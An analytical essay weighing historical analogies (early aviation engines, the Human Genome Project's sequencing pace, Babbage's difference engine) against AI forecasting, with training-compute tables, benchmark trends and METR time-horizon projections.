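The essay's evidence about timing is a graph of engine power per unit of weight. Kokotajlo guessed that this ratio was the key variable before he had any data, then found that the ratio for the Wrights' engine was close to that of bird muscle. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, later collected figures for other engines, mostly from before 1910. The ratio rose over time, and people first flew at about the time it reached the level of bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

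The data are rough. Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many engines, and for steam he often had only the weight of a whole locomotive, which understates the engine's power for its weight. The line for birds comes from one species. Kokotajlo says doubling or halving it would change little, which is probably true for a claim about decades. The bigger weakness is that Kokotajlo already knew when the Wrights flew, so his guess was less likely to be wrong than a real forecast.

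The failures of Maxim and Langley are evidence against his argument, since both had plenty of power. So is the lack of improvement in other inventors' machines between 1799 and 1905, when engines improved enormously. Many of those machines were gliders, which need no engine, so better engines were evidently not leading people to better wings or controls.

Kokotajlo claimed that crude designs would fly with much better engines. As an example, he imagined a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady. Readers pointed out that a low centre of gravity doesn't steady such a craft, and he agreed that his example had undermined his claim, though he still believed it. His mistake was about control, which the Wrights thought was the basic problem and which extra power doesn't solve.

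But a minimum amount of power really is necessary, and a rough calculation shows how close the Wrights were to it. Their Flyer weighed 750 pounds with its pilot, including a 170-pound engine, and needed about 12 horsepower. If the wings keep the same angle to the air, drag rises in proportion to weight and the necessary speed rises with its square root, so:

**horsepower needed = 12 × (total weight ÷ 750)^1.5**

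A larger engine gives more power but also adds weight, and no engine heavier than about 27 pounds per horsepower could keep the Flyer up, whatever its size. This limit is generous, because it assumes that the same wooden frame could carry more than twice the load. The Wrights' engine weighed 14.2 pounds per horsepower. The engine and boiler of Henri Giffard's 1852 steam airship weighed roughly 100 pounds per horsepower, so the Wrights could not have flown with the engines of that time, whatever they knew about wings.

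Engines therefore set the earliest possible date for powered flight. Maxim's machine suggests that a rich inventor had enough power by 1894, nine years before anyone made a controlled flight, and Wilbur Wright thought that ordinary builders had it by 1901. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew in Paris in 1906 and Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in 1909, which suggests that without the Wrights the wait would have been only a few years longer. However, French builders had heard about the Wrights' gliders from Chanute in 1903, so their success wasn't independent. Engines did determine the decade in which powered flight arrived, but only because people solved the other problems within about ten years, and one case can't show that they usually do.

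### Flight evolved several times

Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved flight separately, but human-level intelligence evolved only once. If evolving repeatedly is a sign that a problem is easy, then intelligence looks much harder than flight, and flight is a misleading precedent for AI.

Moravec answered part of this objection. Octopuses and people inherited only a primitive nerve net from their common ancestor, yet an octopus can work out how to pull the cork from a glass bowl to reach a lobster. Crows can recognise up to seven objects without counting, while people can recognise only three or four. So moderate intelligence evolved more than once. The step from an octopus to an engineer may still be the hard part, and it happened only once.

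How often something evolved is also a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer. Animals almost never evolved wheels, which people build easily. Very large brains may be rare because they need so much energy, which is less of a constraint for engineers than for animals. On the other hand, the fact that human intelligence evolved at all is only weak evidence that it is easy to produce, since any species able to discuss the question must live on a planet where such intelligence evolved. The objection makes flight a weaker guide to the difficulty of AI but doesn't affect Kokotajlo's point about intricacy.

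### Has AI passed the human-lifetime milestone?

Kokotajlo's equivalent of bird muscle is a network as big as a human brain that trains for as long as a human lifetime. The usual way to turn this into a number is to multiply the brain's speed by the length of a life. A common estimate of the brain's speed is 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 10⁹ seconds is about 32 years:

**10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations**

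Developers published enough detail to calculate the training compute of GPT-3, Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama 3.1. The figures for GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 4 are estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Human lifetimes at 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 40 |
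| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

On this version, AI passed the milestone in about 2022. But the brain's speed is very uncertain. Moravec put it at 10 trillion (10¹³) operations per second by comparing the retina with computer vision programs and scaling up by the number of neurons. By 2000 he had raised his estimate to nearly 10¹⁴. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. At the low end, a lifetime is only 10²² operations, and GPT-3 had already used thirty times as many. At the high end, it is 10²⁶, and only Grok 4 exceeds that among the models in the table.

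Moravec was estimating when a computer could run a mind, which is a different question from when one could be trained. He predicted that a $10,000 machine would reach 10 trillion operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. He was right about the hardware, since by 2020 a video game graphics card costing under $1,000 could do that. But such a card didn't give anyone a human-level mind. Training one with a lifetime's worth of computation would take about 32 years at 10 trillion operations per second.

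Comparing networks with the brain by size gives another answer. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. The closest equivalent in a network is its parameters, the adjustable strengths of its connections. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 had 405 billion, about 1/250 of the number of synapses in the brain. Developers of the largest recent models mostly keep the models' sizes secret, but none has announced a network with 100 trillion parameters.

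How can a model have so much more training than a brain and so many fewer connections? For a language model, training compute is roughly:

**6 × number of parameters × number of tokens**

A token is a word or part of a word. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 4 × 10²⁵, operations. A child hears on the order of 100 million words by early adolescence. So developers passed the milestone with networks much smaller than a brain, trained on far more text than any person could read. Training a network with 100 trillion parameters on as much text as Llama 3.1 would take about 9 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly twenty times the estimate for Grok 4.

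Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" vague, and said that the milestone might be further off than it seemed. This vagueness makes his claim hard to test. His character Shorty expects the remaining details to take a few years at most after the milestone. Those years are nearly over if the milestone was reached in 2022, but they may not have begun if it requires a brain-sized network trained on as much text as Llama 3.1.

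After 2022, language models became useful enough for hundreds of millions of people to consult them, and they learned to write working software and solve difficult mathematics problems. GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the ten-area measure of AGI. There is still no agreement that any system is AGI. This record fits Shorty's view better than that of Longs, the character who doubted that the milestone was relevant at all, but steady progress unrelated to the brain's numbers would look much the same.

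The history of flight also partly answers the worry about data efficiency. Language models still need at least a hundred thousand times more words than a child does, but they became useful anyway, just as aeroplanes did without matching birds' energy efficiency. The worry still applies to tasks for which nobody has trillions of examples, such as running a company for ten years.

### How much comes from compute and how much from algorithms?

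If compute is the engine, better algorithms are the wings and propellers, because they let developers reach the same performance with less training compute. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Halving every eight months is a reduction by a factor of about 2.8 each year. Over roughly the same period, developers increased the compute they used for the largest models by a factor of four or five a year.

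Compute grows 4.5 times and efficiency 2.8 times each year, so a developer gains as much annually as it would from 12.6 times more compute and no new ideas. Because the two effects multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which gives about 59 percent to compute and about 41 percent, a large share, to algorithms. Better algorithms also change what the human-lifetime milestone implies, since 10²⁴ operations now produce far more performance than they did in 2020.

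Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT questioned what the efficiency figure means in a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The earlier estimate implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the researchers removed important innovations one at a time from small models, those innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. Counting other innovations from published work brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so it is much larger in big models than in the small ones tested.

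If that is right, nobody can divide progress neatly into compute and ideas, because the value of the best idea depended on how much compute people had. The Wrights could discover a better wing with a six-inch model and no engine, and the same wing was better at full size. But an AI researcher with a small computer might try a design as good as the transformer and see little reason to prefer it. The case that compute sets the date of advances is therefore stronger in AI than the case for engines was in flight, since extra compute also helps people recognise which ideas are worth having.

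## Was the Human Genome Project nearly finished at 1 percent?

The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 as a fifteen-year plan to read the roughly 3 billion bases, or chemical letters, of human DNA. The project's records mostly support the numbers in Kurzweil's account of how it went from 1 percent to completion on schedule. His further claim that people underestimate AI in the same way is much weaker, because biologists knew roughly how long the genome was, while nobody knows how much work AGI will take.

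### Kurzweil's arithmetic

The critics in Kurzweil's story, which comes from O'Keefe (2007), in *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, called the project impossible at the 1 percent mark. At a constant pace they would have been right, since 1 percent in seven years means 700 years for the whole. But if the total doubles every year, it goes from 1 percent to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and passes 100 during the seventh year. The exact number of doublings is:

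**log₂(100 ÷ 1) ≈ 6.6**

*Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* quotes a passage from Kurzweil's 2005 book that starts the story earlier. According to Kurzweil, biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome and expected the rest to take a century or more. At a constant pace it would have taken 10,000 years, so even these sceptics were assuming the work would get much faster. Getting from one ten-thousandth to the whole takes about 13.3 doublings. At one doubling a year from 1990, the work would be done in 2003, the year the project announced that it had finished.

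The two versions are consistent if progress is measured in doublings. A project that starts at 0.01 percent is halfway through at 1 percent, because going from 0.01 percent to 1 percent takes as many doublings as going from 1 percent to 100 percent.

### How much had the project sequenced?

The answer depends on what one counts. In August 1997 the National Library of Medicine announced that GenBank, the public DNA database, held nearly 10 percent of the human genome. Three months later JASON (1997), a review by scientists who advise the US government, put the share at only 2.7 percent. JASON counted only continuous stretches of at least 10,000 bases, and GenBank also held many short fragments, which probably explains most of the difference.

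JASON's number came from a tally that Jared Roach started as a graduate student at the University of Washington. On the tally's web page, Strategic Genomics' *How much of the human genome has been sequenced?*, he says he left out data with more than one error in 10,000 bases and tried not to count the same DNA twice. Strategic Genomics' *Methods* describes how he compared 1.7 million random pairs of sequences to estimate their overlap, then cut his total for March 2000 from 621 million bases to 571 million.

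The table lists finished sequence, which meets this standard of accuracy, separately from the total, which also includes "working draft" sequence with gaps and more errors. Where a source gives a number of bases, the percentage is that number divided by 3 billion.

| Date | Finished (percent) | Finished or in draft (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | about 0.01 in a year, by Kurzweil's account | – |
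| 1995 | goal of 0.3, which planners expected to miss | – |
| Late 1996 | 1 | – |
| May 1997 | 1.3 | – |
| November 1997 | 2.7 | – |
| October 1998 | 6 | – |
| March 1999 | 9 | 16 |
| Spring 2000 | 19 | 73 |
| June 2000 | 24 | 85 |
| Late 2001 | 55 | 97 |
| 2003 | 95 | – |

The 1996 figure comes from *Ramping Up for Production Sequencing* (1996), in the project's newsletter, *Human Genome News*. The late 2001 figure comes from Maher's *A Flood in Genomics*. The last row uses Roach's final count of about 2.85 billion bases.

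Kurzweil's date was slightly off. The project reached 1 percent after six years and was approaching 3 percent after seven. His doubling rate is about right on average, since the finished share grew from 1 percent to 95 percent between late 1996 and spring 2003, which is 6.6 doublings in roughly six and a half years.

But the finished share doubled about every nine months only until June 2000. From then until spring 2003, laboratories finished about 25 percent of the genome each year, so growth was closer to linear than exponential. Projecting the nine-month doublings forward from June 2000 would have put the end in early 2002, more than a year too soon. The project's leaders were also too optimistic. When they announced the draft in June 2000, they said that the final sequence would probably come "considerably ahead" of its 2003 target, according to *International Human Genome Sequencing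 Consortium Announces "Working Draft" of Human Genome* (2000), from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), one of the project's main funders. The final sequence came in April 2003.

The total including draft sequence grew much faster for a while. By spring 2000 it had reached 2.18 billion bases, four months after the project passed one billion, according to an announcement archived by the U.S. Department of Energy (2022).

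### Why output grew so fast

The project sequenced very little in its early years because its leaders had planned to do other things first. JASON explains that a sequencing machine of the 1990s could read at most 700 or 800 bases at a time, so laboratories had to break DNA into short overlapping pieces, read them, and use the overlaps to put them back in order. Putting them in order is hard when the same sequence occurs in many places. The public project's scientists therefore worked with large fragments whose positions they already knew, and broke them up one at a time.

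Sequencing the genome required maps, so the project's first five-year plan, NIH and DOE's *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), listed genetic mapping as its first goal. Until 1996 the project concentrated on maps, software and automation. By then it had produced 1 percent of the sequence but had completed a much larger share of the work.

Some of the early maps were less useful than people had hoped. *Toward a Complete Human Genome Sequence* (1998) points out that the most comprehensive ones consisted of large pieces of human DNA carried in yeast. Researchers considered these pieces unsuitable for large-scale sequencing, so laboratories used pieces carried in bacteria instead.

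Trials of large-scale sequencing began in 1996. The project declared them a success in March 1999, after cutting the average cost to 20 to 30 cents a base, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*. Laboratories also began buying a new generation of automated machines, which separate DNA fragments in thin tubes called capillaries instead of in slabs of gel that technicians had to prepare. Human Genome News' *Human Genome Project Milestones Celebrated at White House* (2000) attributes the faster pace to these machines and to the bacterial fragments.

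Bob Waterston, who ran one of the largest sequencing centres, gave a less diplomatic account (Russo, *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*). He named two causes, better machines and a competitor, and showed his audience a large photograph of a scowling Craig Venter. Venter headed Celera Genomics, a private venture that had announced plans in May 1998 to produce a version of the genome four years before the public project's 2005 deadline. Scientists on the public project insisted that this wasn't a race. Within months of Celera's announcement, their leaders promised a working draft of their own (Smaglik, *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*). The following spring they moved the draft's deadline from December 2001 to spring 2000, and NHGRI and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, committed about $159 million to four sequencing groups.

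The decision to publish a draft first explains much of the jump in 2000. Finishing a stretch of DNA means closing gaps and resolving contradictions, which takes much more labour than the first pass. Laboratories put this off so they could cover far more of the genome with the same machines and staff. They produced over 60 percent of the draft in its last six months.

Output kept doubling partly because funders kept paying for more sequencing. The cost of sequencing fell more slowly in this period than the yearly halving that Kurzweil described. JASON gives a best cost of 50 cents a base in 1997. By November 2002 the project's cost was under 9 cents, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which implies that it halved about every two years. (JASON warns that laboratories calculated their costs differently, so this is rough.) Over the same five years, annual capacity rose from about 100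 million bases to more than 1,400 million. If capacity grew fourteenfold while the cost per base fell by a factor of five or six, annual spending on sequencing must have more than doubled.

### Was the project ever behind?

According to a summary from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the planners of the second five-year plan expected the project to miss one early goal, which was to sequence 10 million human bases by 1995. The project had received less money than the first plan assumed. Even so, the U.S. Department of Energy reported in 1993 that the initial goals, which were mostly for maps and tools, were "well within reach".

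The revised plan called for sequencing 80 million bases by September 1998. Laboratories reached that total in November 1997, ten months early. The project was therefore ahead of its sequencing schedule when Kurzweil's critics were supposedly dismissing it.

JASON found the remaining work "sobering". To finish by 2005, laboratories would have to average 400 million bases a year. Annual capacity would have to start at 50 million bases in 1998 and double every eighteen months for seven years. The official reviewers had therefore already done an exponential calculation like Kurzweil's. They correctly thought the goal would need better technology, and capacity then grew faster than they had said was necessary.

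The project's best-known opponents argued that it was wasteful or unnecessary. In 1990 the biochemist Martin Rechsteiner called it "a waste of national resources", and the microbiologist Bernard Davis told a Senate hearing that individual researchers would sequence the genome even without an organised project. Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution* traces much of this opposition to fear of losing research grants. Some biochemists may well have expected the work to take centuries, but that wasn't the main public argument against it.

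### What "complete" meant in 2000, 2003 and 2022

On 26 June 2000 President Clinton celebrated the working draft at the White House. At a press conference in London the same day, a scientist explained that the project had covered 97 percent of the genome, sequenced 87 percent and brought only 24 percent to full accuracy. Walgate's *Public or private?* describes a puzzled man from CNN asking why the scientists hadn't waited until they had finished. The reply was that they had always said there would be a draft by 2000, but less than two years earlier the plan had been for a draft by the end of 2001.

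"Covered" here meant that the project had large fragments spanning that part of the genome, even if nobody had read them all. Researchers could already recognise tens of thousands of genes in the draft, and had used it to find dozens of genes involved in disease. But identifying a single-letter mutation in a patient requires the accuracy of finished sequence, according to the Sanger Centre's *Public consortium launches final phase of human genome sequencing* (2000).

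In April 2003 the project declared the genome complete. It had sequenced about 99 percent of its target, with a few hundred gaps. But the target had always excluded long, highly repetitive regions, such as the centres of the chromosomes, which the project's methods could not handle. Roach divides the finished length by his original estimate of 3.1 billion bases and gets 92 percent. He says the shortfall is partly real and partly because the genome is a little smaller than people had thought.

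The missing regions took another nineteen years. In 2022 the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published a gapless sequence of 3.055 billion bases, which added or corrected nearly 200 million. It covered every chromosome except the Y, which followed in 2023. At the capacity of late 2002, laboratories could have read 200 million bases in under two months, but they couldn't have put them in the right order, because pieces a few hundred bases long from a repetitive region look almost identical. Researchers needed new machines that read many thousands of bases at a time. In 1997 JASON had called the short reads a "basic deficiency" of the technology, and had also noticed that few users outside the genome projects had much need for longer ones.

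The project took about six and a half years to go from 1 percent to more than 90, and most of the rest took three times as long. Kurzweil is right that a project can be nearly finished at 1 percent, but the last 8 percent can still take a long time if it needs a method that nobody has yet.

### Asking AI researchers how far they have come

Starting in 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers he met what fraction of the way to human-level ability their own subfield had moved in the previous twenty years, and whether progress was speeding up. A typical answer was 5 to 10 percent, with no acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance takes 200 to 400 years, so Hanson concluded that AI would need that long to reach human level in half of its subfields, and longer to become broadly capable.

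The results depend heavily on who answers. Hanson's informal survey gives an average of 372 years. The same method applied to a larger survey from 2016 gives 36 years for all respondents and 142 years for those who had worked in their subfield for at least twenty years. The method assumes a constant pace, but 67 percent of respondents in the larger survey and 44 percent in Hanson's said that progress was accelerating.

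Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, argued that the constant pace leads to absurd results. He illustrates the problem with compound interest. One dollar that grows by 10 percent a year becomes 10 billion dollars after about 242 years:

**log(10,000,000,000) ÷ log(1.1) ≈ 242**

It reaches 1 billion dollars, a tenth of the goal, only after about 217 years. Someone who multiplied that time by ten would predict 2,170 years in total, but the remaining nine-tenths would take just 24 more years. Counting doublings instead of dollars avoids this error.

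Xu and Shulman then apply this to computing. In the twenty years that Hanson asked about, the computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold. Suppose that growth is part of "business as usual" and continues for 372 years. If spending on the largest training run rises with the world economy at 3.5 percent a year, it grows by a factor of about 10⁵. If the price of computation falls tenfold every 7.7 years, a dollar buys about 10⁴⁸ times as much. GPT-3 used about 10²³ operations, so the largest training run would reach:

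**10²³ × 10⁵ × 10⁴⁸ = 10⁷⁶ operations**

That is an absurd amount. For comparison, Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) uses 10⁴⁵ operations as an upper limit on the useful computation in all of evolution, which did produce human intelligence. Xu and Shulman conclude that researchers' estimates of progress will rise faster as computing power grows, and that most of the apparent distance will be covered at the end. They point out that people would probably place an AI as clever as a chimpanzee well below 90 percent of the way to human level, even though a chimpanzee's brain is at least a tenth the size of a human's.

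This is a good argument against reading Hanson's percentages as a timetable, but it relies on computing power being the main obstacle. If researchers lack some essential idea, even 10⁷⁶ operations might not help, and the absurd total would show only that computation was the wrong thing to extrapolate. The argument also can't be used to predict a date. Developers can't multiply their budgets forever, and if progress depends on growth in computing power, it should slow when that growth does.

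### The genome had a known length

Dividing the number of bases sequenced by 3 billion gives a meaningful measure of progress, because estimates of the genome's length varied by only a few percent and most bases were about equally hard to sequence. No comparable total exists for AGI, so when one of Hanson's respondents answered "5 percent", nobody could specify the total that the figure referred to.

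Kurzweil's own use of the analogy has this problem. O'Keefe reports that in 2007 Kurzweil thought humanity was near its "1% moment" in technological growth and expected computers to surpass people in intelligence by 2027. Kurzweil also said that information technologies were doubling in power every year. At that rate, 1 percent becomes 100 percent in less than seven years, so the genome arithmetic would have given 2014. Reaching 100 percent in 2027 would require a doubling only every three years. He based the 2027 date on arguments other than the 1 percent figure.

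Erdil proposes something closer to a real total. He suggests that matching the brain requires finding a learning algorithm as good as the one evolution found, and guesses that this will take between the computation developers have already used and his evolutionary limit of 10⁴⁵ operations. If they have used 10³⁰ so far, fifteen factors of ten remain. He expects the cumulative total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the fifteen. If success is equally likely at each factor of ten, the chance of success by 2030 is 3 in 15, or 20 percent. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, though he thinks the real figure is higher because developers can compensate for worse algorithms with more computation.

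This makes the assumptions visible, but the answer depends heavily on the upper limit, and nobody has good evidence for choosing one. If 10³⁶ operations were certain to be enough, the same thousandfold growth would give a 50 percent chance.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, so its total is known. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September. The score doubled about seven times in under six months.

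The rise in scores from 0.5 percent to 63 percent in half a year doesn't mean that AI went from 0.5 percent of the way to AGI to 63 percent, and the foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. The score also depends on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9 percent with one that used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's memory of the game.

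Benchmarks also measure progress poorly when scores are near 0 or 100 percent. A model can improve a lot while still failing every problem, and once it solves nearly all of them, its score has little room to rise. Epoch AI built Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark from extremely hard mathematics problems. The best score was about 5 percent at its launch in July 2025 and 97.6 percent in September 2026, when Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the strongest models. By then, Epoch had also found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and cut the tier from 50 problems to 43.

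Erdil makes a broader objection to extrapolating from what AI can already do. He describes a 2016 list of AI's abilities that left out programming, mathematics and answering questions, all of which became central within ten years. Benchmarks measure progress only on abilities that somebody thought to test. He accepts that extrapolation works better for tasks that models can already do a little.

### Time horizons

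METR, which evaluates AI models, uses a measure with no maximum score. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the model's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

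The model fails half of the tasks that take 320 minutes, so a horizon of that length doesn't mean that people can leave it alone for five hours. The tasks also have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, unlike a lot of office work. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. By May the best models had reached the limit of what METR could reliably measure with its current tasks. It measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

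The horizon has grown exponentially, as the genome's finished sequence did up to 2000, but METR's estimates of the speed differ. In the January table the doubling time was 89 days if the trend starts in 2024, and about 196 days if it starts in 2019. To see how much this matters, start from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, when Anthropic released it, and calculate:

**days needed = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ 320 minutes)**

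With 167 working hours in a month and 2,000 in a year, the dates are:

| Task length for a skilled person | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 5.0 | February 2027 | July 2028 |
| One year | 8.6 | December 2027 | June 2030 |
| Ten years | 11.9 | October 2028 | April 2032 |

The two dates are seventeen months apart for a month-long task and three and a half years apart for a ten-year one. METR's correction matters much less. If the true starting value were 20 percent lower, every date in the table would be only one month later at the faster rate or two months later at the slower. The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated a doubling time of about four months for a stricter version of the measure that requires 80 percent success. That rate is between the two used in the table.

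People who accept the same doubling time could still differ by years on when AGI will arrive, depending on which row they count as AGI. Every row is also far beyond 16 hours, so METR would need new and much longer tasks to test whether a model had reached any of them. It would also have to time skilled people on those tasks, which would take a year for a year-long task.

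## Why was Babbage's difference engine not finished?

The Human Genome Project had a workable plan and a growing budget, and it finished on time. Charles Babbage's difference engine, a mechanical calculator that he began in London in the 1820s, also had a workable plan and government money, but nobody completed one of his engines until the 1990s. The Science Museum in London built an engine from his drawings to test the usual explanation, that Victorian workshops couldn't make metal parts precisely enough, and the results cast doubt on it. If the explanation were right, Babbage's engine would be a good warning that a correct design for a thinking machine might have to wait generations for the right hardware.

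### Making a table by addition

Babbage wanted to get rid of the errors in printed mathematical tables, which navigators, astronomers and bankers relied on. Swade, in *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer*, describes how Babbage and the astronomer John Herschel compared two independently prepared sets of astronomical calculations in 1821. They found so many discrepancies that Babbage wished steam had done the work. (Doron Swade was the museum curator who later led the reconstruction.)

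A difference engine tabulates polynomials, which are sums of whole-number powers of a variable, each multiplied by a constant. One example is x² + x + 41. Working out each value directly takes multiplication, which is hard to mechanise. The method of differences needs only addition:

| x | x² + x + 41 | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | – | – |
| 1 | 43 | 2 | – |
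| 2 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 71 | 10 | 2 |

The first difference is how much the value has risen since the row above, and the second difference is how much the first difference has risen. The second difference is always 2, so anyone can extend the table without knowing the formula. To find the value for x = 6, one adds 2 to the previous first difference (10 + 2 = 12), then adds the result to the previous value (71 + 12 = 83).

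The third difference of a cubic polynomial is constant, the fourth difference of a quartic is constant, and so on. Logarithms and trigonometric functions aren't polynomials, but polynomials can approximate them closely over a short range, so the method works for most of the tables people wanted. The method also makes checking easy, because each value depends on the one before. If the last value in a run is right, the earlier ones very probably are too.

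Babbage's engines hold each number in a vertical column of wheels, with one wheel per digit and the units at the bottom. For x² + x + 41, three columns might hold 47, 4 and 2. The machine adds the third column to the second, making 6, and then the second to the first, making 53.

Carrying is the difficult part. Adding 6 to 47 turns the units wheel from 7, past 9, to 3. As the wheel passes 9, it sets a spring-loaded catch. Later in the cycle, a rotating arm meets the catch and pushes the tens wheel from 4 to 5. The hardest case is adding 1 to a row of 9s, because each carry causes another.

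A gear wheel can also stop halfway between two digits, which would make the number meaningless. In Babbage's later design, wedges drop between the teeth to correct small errors of position. Swade explains in *Automatic Computation* that if a wheel is more than 2¼ degrees out of place, the wedge strikes a tooth and jams the engine. Babbage preferred this to letting the engine print a wrong answer.

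The difference engine can only do this repeated addition. Babbage's Analytical Engine, which he conceived by 1834, was a design for a general-purpose computer. Punched cards would have specified which operations to perform and in what order. It would have had a "store" for numbers and a separate "mill" to work on them, and it could have repeated steps or chosen between them based on an earlier result. The evidence about whether anyone could have built the two machines is very different, though people often confuse them.

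### The money and the quarrel

Babbage had a small working model by mid-1822. In June 1823 the chancellor of the exchequer granted him £1,500 towards a full-sized machine, Difference Engine No. 1. They settled this in a private interview, and apparently neither side wrote anything down (Swade 2004, *Babbage, Charles*). Babbage always maintained that the government had commissioned him to complete the engine and would pay whatever it cost.

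The design had about 25,000 parts and would have weighed several tons. Babbage hired the toolmaker Joseph Clement to make the parts. Work went slowly, partly because money arrived irregularly, and partly because Babbage spent a year travelling in Europe after his wife, father and two of his children died in 1827. The Royal Society reviewed the project in 1829 and 1831 and supported it both times. In late 1832 Clement assembled about one-seventh of the calculating section as a demonstration, which had some 2,000 parts and still works.

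A few months later the project collapsed over where to do the work. Clement's workshop was in south London, several miles from Babbage's house. *Ideas Embodied in Metal* (2019) says that Babbage's chief draughtsman urged him to have all the drawings made at his own premises, and that the engineer Marc Brunel wanted the engine built close to Babbage's garden. A new fireproof workshop was built beside the house. Clement demanded compensation for moving, Babbage disputed it, and in March 1833 Clement stopped work and dismissed his men. Babbage later complained that Clement had started with one good lathe in a small front kitchen and ended with a converted chapel and tools worth thousands of pounds.

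By then Clement had made about 12,000 parts, nearly all for the calculating section. About 12,000 more, for the printing section, remained to be made. The government had spent £17,478, enough to buy 22 steam locomotives, which then cost £784 each. If the remaining parts had cost as much as the first half, the total would have been about £35,000. That is a rough guess, because Clement already had the tools, which would have lowered the cost, but the printing parts were less repetitive, which would have raised it.

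Babbage then made the project harder to finish. The government had paid for half of the difference engine when he conceived a better machine, the Analytical Engine, and advised officials to move the funding to it. After years of inconclusive letters, the Treasury asked the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, for his opinion in 1842, and he called the difference engine "useless". That November Babbage met the prime minister, Robert Peel, intending to propose a new way of sharing the cost. They argued, and Babbage walked out before he had explained it. The government gave up on the project that year.

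Between 1847 and 1849 Babbage drew up Difference Engine No. 2, which used what he had learned from the Analytical Engine. It was designed to handle longer numbers than the first design while using about a third as many parts. He offered the plans to the government in 1852, without success.

### Could Victorian workshops make the parts?

Swade could find no evidence from Babbage's own time that the limits of metalworking stopped him from finishing the engine. The section that Clement assembled in 1832 is evidence that they did not. But a machine with seven times as much mechanism might jam even if a small one runs smoothly, and nobody had tested a complete engine.

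In 1985 Allan Bromley of the University of Sydney, who had studied Babbage's drawings, proposed that the museum build No. 2 in time for the bicentenary of Babbage's birth in 1991. The museum chose No. 2 over No. 1 because it was cheaper and its drawings had survived complete. But the drawings did not specify materials, manufacturing methods or the precision required, according to *Charles Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2* (Swade, 1996). The team had to decide how precise the parts should be. If they had used the highest precision modern industry could offer, the result would not have shown whether the engine could have been built in the 1840s.

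Bromley and Michael Wright of the Science Museum measured surviving parts of the first engine and found that Clement's copies of the same part differed by only 1.5 to 2 thousandths of an inch, about the width of a fine human hair. The team chose a modern engineering standard that they were confident nineteenth-century craftsmen could meet, and took care not to make any part more precisely than Clement's work showed was possible. However, they used computer-controlled machine tools and welded parts that Babbage would have forged.

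The drawings contained mistakes. Babbage had left out a way to lock the number wheels once they were set, so setting up a calculation would have disturbed the starting values. More seriously, the carry mechanism could not work as drawn, because some wheels turned the wrong way. Bromley fixed this by mirroring the faulty parts. The team also added gearing that made the handle four times easier to turn but the machine four times slower.

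None of these faults affected the principle. Engineers find mistakes like these while building a machine, and Babbage never started building this one.

The team had finished assembling the three-ton calculating section by May 1991, but it kept jamming, and they spent months tracing the causes. On 29 November it calculated the first hundred seventh powers (1, 128, 2,187...) without an error. In 2002 the museum completed the printing section, which has another 4,000 parts.

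The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* concludes that the precision achievable at the time did not limit Babbage, and that his engine would have worked if he had built it. This seems right for No. 2, provided he had corrected the drawings as he went. It is also a reasonable inference for No. 1, since the parts Bromley and Wright measured came from that machine. But No. 1 needed three times as many parts as No. 2 to do the same job, and nobody has assembled a complete one.

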